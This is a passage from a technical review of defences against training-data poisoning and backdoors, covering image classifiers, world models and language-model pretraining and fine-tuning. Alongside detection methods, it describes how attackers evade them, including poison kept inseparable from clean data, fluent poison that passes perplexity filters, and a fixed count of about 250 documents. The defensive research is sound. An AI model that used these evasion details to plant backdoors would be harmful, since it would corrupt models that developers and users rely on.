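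The spectral signatures method failed here with 250 poisoned images, although it had stopped every attack of that size in Tran and colleagues' table. The two studies used different marks and classes, so success against one trigger is weak evidence that the method will work against another.

SPECTRE also found clean-label poison. In these attacks, the poisoned images were correctly labelled as deer, but the attacker had altered them to be harder to recognise and then added a mark, so the network learned to rely on the mark. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine tests, including those with only 62 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed none in the tests with 62.

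All three methods need a rough estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. SPECTRE and spectral signatures both remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images, but SPECTRE removes them only from the class that looks most suspicious, so it discards far fewer clean images. It identified the right class in every attack that had a success rate above 33%.

### Poison that does not separate

All these methods depend on a network representing poisoned and clean images differently. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker can largely avoid this difference without controlling the training process. Their two attacks discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that its representations of poisoned images remain mixed with those of clean ones.

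The table compares these attacks with six standard ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set. One of the standard attacks was clean-label, and the two new attacks also added some correctly labelled images with the trigger. The ranges show how results vary across attacks, and each result is an average of three runs.

| Defence | Poison removed, six standard attacks | Poison removed, two new attacks | Clean images removed |
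|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 10% to 13% | 4.2% to 4.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 0% to 7% | 0.2% to 0.5% |

After SPECTRE had filtered the data, the new attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images was within half a percentage point of a clean network's, so normal testing would not have revealed the attacks.

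The new attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues increased the number of falsely labelled images to 1,000, because so many copies of the trigger still produce a strong signal. Some difference between poisoned and clean images remained even in the smaller attacks, but the researchers could see it only because they knew which images were poisoned, and a defender doesn't know that.

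Malware classifiers pose a similar problem. The clean-label attacks in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) worked against several types of model and on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. Severi and colleagues tried several defences and found complete protection difficult, especially when the poisoned files resembled legitimate ones. The 2026 study *Weaponizing Ground Truth* reached a similar conclusion about newer defences.

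### Backdoors and natural features

Some researchers doubt that a general test for backdoors is possible. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nothing in the data distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Each poisoned photograph was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat, so an unpoisoned dataset could contain the same pictures.

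They also found triggers that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", whatever else the picture contains. Earlier research found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. A detector that looks only at the data would have to treat hats, tennis balls and antlers alike, because the difference is whether someone intended them as triggers.

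*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports this argument with a test of activation clustering. The researchers found triggers that worked on normally trained networks, then compared sets of clean images with sets that also included images with these triggers. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers.

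Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the attack or the clean data, and can fail when that assumption is wrong. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that the network represents poisoned and clean images separately. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, that poison doesn't help the network classify clean images, or that every useful natural feature appears in more images than the attacker can alter. The argument does not rule out detection by someone with more information, such as a set of images known to be clean or a record of who supplied each one.

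Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the network's average performance on images with a feature when exactly *k* other training images have that feature. The strength is the gain from one more:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A successful backdoor should be strong in this sense. The network doesn't connect the trigger with the attacker's label when trained without poison, so *g*(0) is low, but it nearly always does when trained with all the poison, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

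The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector estimates how much every training image affects the network's output on every other image. For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 networks, usually on random halves of the data, and fitted a linear model to the results. Each backdoored image makes the network more confident about the labels of the others, so the detector searches for the group of images with the strongest mutual effects. An exact search is impractical, so the detector starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this strengthens the group's mutual effects. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, then removes the images that appeared most often in the resulting groups, usually 10% of the dataset.

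The researchers proved that an exact search would find all the backdoored images and no others if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the linear model is accurate. The approximate search has no such guarantee, but it worked well on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of triggered images that the retrained network classified correctly, so higher is better. In these experiments, a network could classify about 86% to 87% of ordinary images correctly. The percentages in the first column are the amounts of poison, and the dash marks a missing result.

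| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5%, version 1 | 20% | 20% | 31% | 20% | 85% |
| False labels, 1.5%, version 2 | 50% | 49% | 78% | 45% | 84% |
| False labels, 5% | 11% | 11% | 13% | – | 84% |
| Clean-label, altered images, 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 51% | 85% |
| Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 52% | 85% |

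SPECTRE did far worse in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues than in those by Hayase and by Qi and their colleagues, even though Khaddaj's team used its published code. The studies used different networks and attacks, so developers can't rely on the near-perfect figures in the earlier tables without testing the method on data similar to their own.

A rival method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better than the new detector in six of the eight experiments but much worse on the last attack in the table. The new detector also reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

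In one experiment, the central assumption failed at first because the data contained so many poisoned images that half of them could teach the network the backdoor completely. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random samples of 30% of the data instead of 50%. They diagnosed the problem by examining the poisoned images, which a defender could not have identified in advance.

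The reasoning about stronger features also has a weakness. Even if a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the defender has good reason to remove the trigger instead, because an attacker knows about it and plans to use it. Removing the natural feature would damage the dataset and leave the backdoor in place. A clean dataset would be damaged too, because the detector always has a strongest feature to find.

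### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent research still uses both methods from 2018, often as parts of larger defences. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on computer code. Every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral signature scores in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. These applications still assume that poisoned representations are separable from clean ones, but Qi and colleagues had shown that an attacker can make this assumption false.

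For medical images, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two methods. Half of each image's score comes from the rank of its spectral score within its class, and the other half from whether it falls in a suspiciously small cluster. The detector ignores the smaller cluster if it holds more than 35% of the class, because k-means would otherwise produce a false alarm in every clean class. This limit may be too high for other data. It would have flagged two of the ten clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined, because the smaller cluster in each held 30% of the images.

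The detector also has a stricter test, which flags an image only if it is in the small cluster and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't flag more than about 10% of a class. If an attacker has poisoned 20% of the class, at least half of the poisoned images will remain.

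## Detectors built on a small set of verified clean examples

Activation clustering and spectral signatures use only the untrusted data, so an attacker can defeat them by making poisoned examples resemble the clean ones in their class. Even a small trusted set gives the defender an independent reference to compare the rest of the data with. How useful that set is depends on its size and whether its examples are really clean.

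### Comparing each image with verified examples

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cleaned a training set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images using only 22 verified ones. Twenty were clean, two from each class, and the other two were confirmed to be poisoned. With clean examples alone, a detector has to treat every unusual image as suspect. The two poisoned images narrow the search to images that resemble them.

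The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate image collection, so that images of the same class get similar representations. The network never trains on the suspect data, so the poison can't influence it.
2. Use the network to turn each CIFAR-10 image into a list of 256 numbers. The similarity of two images, sim(*i*, *j*), is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction.
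3. Give each untrusted image *i* a score between 0 and 1, where *j* runs over the verified images:
   *g*ᵢ = (sum of e^(τ · sim(*i*, *j*)) over the poisoned ones) / (the same sum over all of them)
4. Remove the image if *g*ᵢ is at least 0.5.

The number τ, which the network learns in training, controls how much the most similar examples dominate the score. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean examples and 0.9 to each of the two poisoned ones. Its score is 0.67, so the defender removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned pair were 0.7, the score would be 0.21 and the defender would keep the image.

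The main tests used three clean-label attacks that each slightly altered 500 images (*p* = 1%) to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. The ranges cover three limits on how much the attacker could alter an image.

| Attack | How the poison works | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Imitates the chosen image's representation | 98–99% | 0.6–1.0% | 15–35% | 0% |
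| Bullseye polytope | Surrounds that representation | 99–100% | 0.7% | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | Pushes training towards the wrong answer | 96–99% | 0.7–0.8% | 75–100% | 0–5% |

*SAGE* itself gives "false-positive rates" of 35% to 51%, but it uses the term for the share of removed images that were clean.

The method was less effective in other tests. It reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90–94% to 13–46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, although the number of successful attacks still fell from 6 to 2 in 20 trials.

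When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, the number of clean images removed by mistake rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. A random draw of 20 images from ten equally common classes misses at least one class 79% of the time. If the confirmed poison consists of altered birds and the clean examples include no birds, ordinary birds may resemble the poison more than they resemble any of the clean examples.

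Finding the two poisoned examples takes more work than checking 22 images. At *p* = 1%, an inspector would have to check about 200 randomly chosen images to come across two, and would have to recognise both. The method also assumes that the remaining poison resembles this pair. An attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this might weaken the attack. The researchers left testing this for future work.

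### Subtracting what clean examples can explain

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, need no confirmed poison, but they use 30 clean references for every class. Their method looks for backdoors that make a model choose one particular class:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data and record the representation *h*ᵢ of each image.
2. Find the mixture of clean references from the same class that comes closest to *h*ᵢ. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1.
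3. Subtract the mixture, which leaves the remainder *r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ.
4. Within each class, fit a statistical model in which some remainders centre on zero and the others centre on a shared shift, *u*.
5. Compare the length of *u* across classes. Continue only with classes where it exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation.
6. In those classes, score each image by how far its remainder extends in the direction of *u*, and flag it if the score is above a threshold calculated from the clean references.

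Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and a class has clean references at (2, 0) and (6, 0). A clean image at (3, 0) is a mixture of the two references, so its remainder is zero. Poisoned images at (3, 4) and (5, 4) both leave a remainder of (0, 4). The subtraction removes the ordinary difference between the two poisoned images and leaves the effect of the trigger.

A large remainder is not enough to identify poison, because 30 images can't represent everything a class contains. Scoring images by the remainder's length instead of its extent along *u* lowered the average true positive rate to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

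The full method did much better. The table compares it with SPECTRE, which the researchers had given the target class and the number of poisoned images.

| Dataset | Clean references | Attacks tested | SCR, true / false positive rate | SPECTRE, true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 12 | 99.7% / 2.0% | 86% / 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 9 | 99.9% / 0.4% | 66% / 0.6% |
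| Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 9 | 99.8% / 0.2% | 66% / 0.3% |

The attacks included false-label and clean-label backdoors, with *p* between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. Removing the flagged images and retraining reduced average attack success to below 1% on every dataset. On unpoisoned data, the method flagged nothing.

One attack was a version of those Qi and colleagues designed to keep poisoned and clean representations mixed. SCR found 98.6% of this poison on CIFAR-10, but *p* was 1% instead of the 0.3% in the original study. This was probably an easier test, since SPECTRE found 83% of the poison after finding almost none in the original study. SCR's result on Tiny ImageNet is more impressive, since it found 98.7% of the poison with *p* at 0.3%, while SPECTRE found 56%.

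The false positive rates look low partly because they are calculated over the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, 2% of the clean images is nearly 1,000. If only the attacked class passed step 5, all of these images came from that class, so the filter removed roughly a fifth of its 5,000 or so clean images. After retraining, accuracy on that class averaged 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed only the poison.

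Step 5 also requires the attacked class to stand out from the others. An attacker who poisoned every class could raise the median along with the individual shifts. Yang and colleagues limit their claims to attacks on a single class.

### Adding up prediction errors over a trajectory

Some robots and simulated agents plan with a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment after each action. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked such models by altering the recordings used to update them. The attacker could change the recorded next state in up to 10% of 5,000 steps to make the agent learn false predictions and plan badly.

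They also tested a detector that compares new recordings with a clean reference model. At each step *t*, it measures the error *x*ₜ, the distance between the predicted and recorded next states. It then updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − κ)

Here *m* is the median error on clean trajectories, and κ is a small allowance for normal variation. The trajectory's score is the highest value that *S*ₜ reaches. Suppose *m* is 0.30 and κ is 0.05. One error of 0.40 adds only 0.05 to the total, but ten in a row add 0.50. The detector can therefore find a series of errors that are each too small to notice alone.

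The attacker can respond by keeping the false states about as far from the reference model's predictions as real ones are. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the attacker prioritises this resemblance over damage. The table's third column gives the chance that a random poisoned trajectory scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Simulated task | Weight on resemblance | Poisoned scores higher | True positive rate | False positive rate |
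|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.1 | 86% | 40% | 6% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.5 | 55% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.9 | 51% | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.1 | 67% | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.5 | 53% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.9 or 0.99 | 52% | 10% | 10% |

A running total helps only if the errors are larger than usual, and at high weights they are not. The attack still reduced the agent's average score by 8% in the pushing task with a weight of 0.9, and by 11% in the walking task with a weight of 0.99. These figures are for a strong attacker who knew the parameters of the detector's reference model.

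### How many clean examples a threshold needs

Hu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, but for the walking task they measured it on only 10 held-out clean trajectories. With so few, the measured rate could only be a multiple of 10%, so the test could not confirm that the detector met the target. One false alarm in 10 is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval). For the pushing task, they had three false alarms in 50 held-out trajectories, which is consistent with a true rate from 1% to 17%. Each set contained 5,000 steps, but the detector produces only one score per trajectory.

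If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that a detector raises no false alarms on *n* clean examples is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A defender who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below *f* therefore needs enough examples to make this chance less than 5%.

| Rate to rule out | Clean examples needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A few hundred verified examples can confirm that the false-alarm rate is at most about 1%, which still allows up to 500 false alarms in 50,000 clean records.

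SCR uses a formula to set thresholds with fewer examples. It assumes that the scores of clean images follow a bell curve, and aims for a false positive rate of 1%. With *k* references in a class, the threshold is

(average reference score) + *t* × (standard deviation) × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *t* comes from a standard statistical table and grows as *k* shrinks. With 30 references, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With five it is 4.1, and with three it is 8.0, so a very small set makes it easy for poison to stay below the threshold. In the experiments, very small sets did worse, and the true positive rate stopped improving much at about 30 references per class.

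The formula missed its 1% target. When the researchers skipped step 5 and applied the thresholds to every class, they flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. They explain that the method fits the direction *u* to the images under inspection, which can raise those images' scores relative to the references even in a clean class. A defender therefore needs to measure the false positive rate on separate clean data that has gone through the whole procedure.

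### When the reference set contains poison

All these calculations assume that the reference set is clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how five defences perform when the set isn't clean.

| Defence and measure | Reference set | Poisoned examples in it | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, poison found | 100 | 1 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
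| MNTD, ability to recognise backdoored models (50% is guessing) | 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| I-BAU, attack success after repairing the model | 1,000 | 8 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success after repairing the model | 1,000 | 30 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, accuracy after training with 20% false labels | 100 | 20 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

A single poisoned image among 100 ruined the frequency detector, which looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies. MW-Net was much more tolerant, and even with 20 mislabelled images in its reference set, it beat the 70% accuracy of training with no defence. A developer therefore has to test how much contamination a particular defence can withstand.

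The earlier examples suggest how contamination could affect the two newer image detectors. In the SAGE example, the suspect image scored 0.67. If one of the 20 "clean" references were poisoned, with the same similarity of 0.9, the score would fall to 0.51. With two, it would fall to 0.41, so the image would stay. In the SCR example, if a poisoned reference were at (4, 4), the mixture could approximate the trigger, and the remainder of the image at (5, 4) would shrink in length from 4 to 0.9. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this effect for SAGE.

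### Finding a clean subset automatically

If the whole dataset is untrusted, the defender can try to extract a clean reference set from it. This is easier than finding all the poison, since the defender needs only a small share of the clean images. Zeng and colleagues found that taking the records with the lowest anomaly scores often did worse than choosing at random. In one test where 10% of a class was poisoned, a method that chose the 100 images nearest to an estimated class centre picked only poisoned images.

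Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained on clean data makes large errors on poisoned data. It looks for a way to divide the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. There are far too many divisions to try, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight *v*ᵢ between 0 and 1. If *L*ᵢ is the model's loss on image *i*, the method works on two problems together:

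- Train the model to minimize Σ *v*ᵢ*L*ᵢ.
- Adjust the weights to maximize Σ (1 − *v*ᵢ)*L*ᵢ.

Meta-Sift tends to give low weights to images that the model can't predict from the others. A small second network computes the weights from the losses, which is faster than adjusting each weight separately. Meta-Sift repeats the process with randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred images, averages the weights, and selects the images with the highest averages in each class.

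On CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of the twelve attacks tested. With reference images chosen this way, the frequency detector found 88.5% of the poisoned images from a standard backdoor attack, compared with 89.3% using a known clean set and 44.9% using a random one.

Larger subsets were less reliable. From 39,209 road-sign images, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean ones when the attacker had flipped labels. Against a clean-label backdoor, its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. SCR's 6,000 references for Tiny ImageNet would be a slightly larger share, 6% of that dataset.

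Meta-Sift's central assumption can also fail. A model trained on other cats might easily classify the cats with hats that Khaddaj and colleagues used as poison, in which case Meta-Sift would be unlikely to exclude them.

### Checking a few hundred examples by hand

Zeng and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train on data from sources they can't vouch for, such as the web, so a guaranteed clean set may not exist. To test whether people could create one by checking a few hundred examples, the researchers hired 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Each annotator inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned, with three annotators assigned to each of 16 attacks.

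On average, the annotators rejected 9% of the clean images. The last column of the table shows how much poison would remain among the images they accepted, given this rejection rate.

| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images missed | Poison among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 11% | 1.3% |
| Image only | over 86% | about 9.5% |

Checking by hand therefore works fairly well against false labels but does almost nothing against subtle changes to correctly labelled images. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the researchers did not test whether people do better with larger ones.

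When poison is rare, a small random sample may be clean even without inspection. At *p* = 0.1%, 300 random images contain no poison 74% of the time. At the annotators' error rates, inspection would raise this to 97% for flipped labels, but only to 75% for altered images. Without inspection, a random set of 1,000 images, the size that several of the defences above use, would be free of poison only 37% of the time.

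SAGE also needs someone to recognise poison, and annotators usually miss the kind of attack it deals with. If they catch 14% of the altered images and *p* is 1%, they would have to inspect about 1,400 images to catch two. They would also flag about 130 clean images, so an expert would have to identify the two poisoned ones among those flagged. This may be realistic during a forensic investigation, when the defender already has evidence of an attack, but it is a lot of work for a routine check.

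A safer option is to collect the reference set separately, for example by photographing new objects or recording a robot under supervision. The defender then knows where every example came from and doesn't have to spot tiny alterations. But the new examples have to resemble the legitimate training data. If the reference photos come from a different camera than the training images, a detector may flag ordinary images because of the camera. A reference set that matches at first may also stop matching as the training data change over time.

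## A few hundred poisoned documents in language-model pretraining

A defender can photograph new objects to build a clean reference set for an image classifier, but nobody can do the same for all the text used to train a large language model. Developers pretrain these models on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from web pages that anyone can write. Researchers studying pretraining poisoning used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That share of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, so attacks seemed to become less practical as models and their training sets grew.

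Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

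Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended with several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until it meets the trigger, then produces gibberish. To measure the effect, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *P*(token *i* | the tokens before it)]

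A perplexity of 12 means the next token was as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. The researchers compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and treated an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The table's last column gives approximate values from Anthropic's published charts.

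| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Increase in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had about 22 times as much poison per token as the largest, yet its backdoor was the weakest. With 500 poisoned documents, the four model sizes ended much closer together, between about 355 and 460.

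### Whether the number stays fixed

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

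These results undercut the advice in a joint information sheet from the NSA and its partners, published five months earlier, which recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a small set of poisoned samples. In the pretraining experiments, twenty times more clean data made no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found fine-tuning attacks that grew stronger when clean data was added.

The same paper shows, though, that the number of poisoned examples needed can vary with the training setup. Models learn from data in batches, and with 128 examples per batch, 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough to make one model answer a user called Michael in German. With 400, the backdoor disappeared. It also failed with batches of 64 or fewer examples. Adding clean data did weaken the attack with 500 poisoned examples once the average batch contained less than one of them.

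The largest model in the 2025 study is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant vulnerable code or get past a model's safety training. The study also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a model into a product. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

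Newer evidence is mixed on how model size affects whether poisoning survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that pretraining backdoors can survive later training on clean data, and did so more often in larger models. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over another and saw the opposite trend. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

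### 250 documents among 100 million

An average over a whole corpus would not reveal 250 poisoned documents. Suppose clean text has a perplexity of 12 and the poison consists entirely of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, which gives it a perplexity of about 200,000. In the training set of the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison would raise the overall perplexity from 12 to about 12.0002. A two-sample test would also miss it. With 100 million documents on each side, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires a gap of about 0.00019 between the two cumulative distributions, and 250 documents can create a gap of at most 0.0000025.

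The defender therefore has to score documents one at a time, and false alarms become the problem. If *p* is the poisoned share of the documents, the share of flags that are correct is

(true positive rate × *p*) / [true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)]

For 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, *p* is 0.00025%. The table assumes a detector that catches 90% of them.

| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Correct flags |
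|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 225 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 225 | 1 in 450 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 225 | 1 in 45 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 225 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 225 | 7 in 10 |

A false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent in most of the experiments described so far, produces about 100,000 false alarms here. Spending one minute on each flagged document would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Confirming that a detector's rate is below 0.001% requires running it on about 300,000 verified clean documents without a single false alarm.

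But a developer doesn't have to read the flagged documents. Deleting all of them costs 0.1% of the corpus, which is trivial for a pipeline that already throws away most of what it collects, and it leaves only 25 poisoned documents in the training set. In the 2025 study, 100 were too few for the attack to work. If that number holds, the defender has a fixed target, and an attacker who inserts *N* documents fails as long as the filter catches at least

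1 − 100/*N*

of them. That is 60% for 250 documents, 80% for 500 and 98% for 5,000. The precision of the filter matters much more to an investigator who wants to find out whether an attack took place.

The formula gives only a rough target. The figure of 100 comes from one kind of backdoor, and the threshold may be lower for others. An attacker who expects the filter can also submit more documents or, as Anthropic notes, make a single page longer. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost all the poison. Whether filtering can work therefore depends first on whether a detector can reach 90%.

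### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter scores each document with an existing language model and discards the ones that are hardest to predict. It should work well on random tokens. A variant that compares two parts of the same document seems well suited to the documents in the 2025 study, which start normally and then turn into nonsense. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits a text in two, computes the perplexity of each part and flags the text if the difference is outside the range found in clean documents. This method is meant to protect documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, so it would still need testing on a pretraining corpus.

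Crude poison can also fail ordinary quality checks. *Winter Soldier* (2025) created pretraining poison without trying to make it look natural, then ran a publicly available quality classifier on it, which rated every poisoned sample as low quality.

Perplexity filtering works poorly against fluent poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased fine-tuning responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless ones, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would have removed the harmless responses first. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) found perplexity filtering ineffective against its attack. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of step-by-step reasoning. A threshold strict enough to remove 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than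 deleting examples at random.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives figures for three fine-tuning datasets, with the filter set to flag at most 5% of clean examples.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests that models wrongly refuse) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

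The poison was easier to predict than the clean text in every dataset. A second filter removed examples with a high loss after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. It failed because the model had already learned the poison, which was also why the loss filter failed on the Enron emails. In the FalseReject data, a random poisoned example almost never had a higher loss than a random clean one.

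If poisoned examples nearly always have a lower loss, a defender could find most of them by flagging unusually low values instead of high ones. According to the paper, poisoned examples do tend to score lower. A filter for both extremes would cover gibberish as well as poison that is unusually easy to learn, but it would raise more false alarms and give attackers a reason to aim for a loss between the extremes.

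More elaborate detectors haven't done much better on fluent text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a dataset in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best, with an F1 score of 0.378, missed most of them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that fine-tuning poison can survive defences that examine the whole dataset.

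### Near-duplicates and repeated strings

Developers already remove duplicate documents from pretraining data, mainly because repeated text wastes training and encourages memorisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current pipeline. The first stage deletes exact copies. The second uses MinHash, which quickly estimates how much two documents overlap, and the third confirms most matches by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. The developers accept some false positives for speed.

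MinHash treats a document as the set of all its short runs of tokens, for example every run of five. The similarity of two documents with sets *A* and *B* is

*J* = (runs in both *A* and *B*) / (runs in either)

The pipeline uses a function to turn every run into a number, and keeps the smallest number for each document. The smallest numbers for two documents match with probability *J*, so repeating this with a few hundred different functions gives a good estimate of *J* without comparing the full texts. If an attacker copies a 1,000-token document and changes 20 tokens that are far apart, each change alters five runs. The two documents then share 896 of their 1,096 distinct runs, so *J* is 0.82 and the copy is easy to recognise.

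The documents in the 2025 study would pass because their openings come from different sources, their endings are random, and they share only the trigger, so *J* is practically zero. To find them, a developer would have to look for that shared string.

Searching an entire corpus for a string is feasible. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models for studying memorisation, built an index that finds exact matches in all their training documents. It used the index to delete documents that overlapped with test passages, then checked the matches by hand. A developer who learns of a suspicious trigger can use this kind of index to retrieve every document that contains it. Without a known trigger, the developer could list strings that occur in a few hundred documents and check whether the text after them is consistently strange. Most strings on that list would be harmless, and the search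 would miss a trigger that is also a common phrase.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model. The defender benefits from this only if they keep the data and search it.

### How much poison an ordinary pipeline removes

Graf and colleagues estimated how much of the text that outsiders add to web pages ends up in a training set. They copied 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced reader comments in the copies with short poisoned questions and answers. They then ran the altered copies through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

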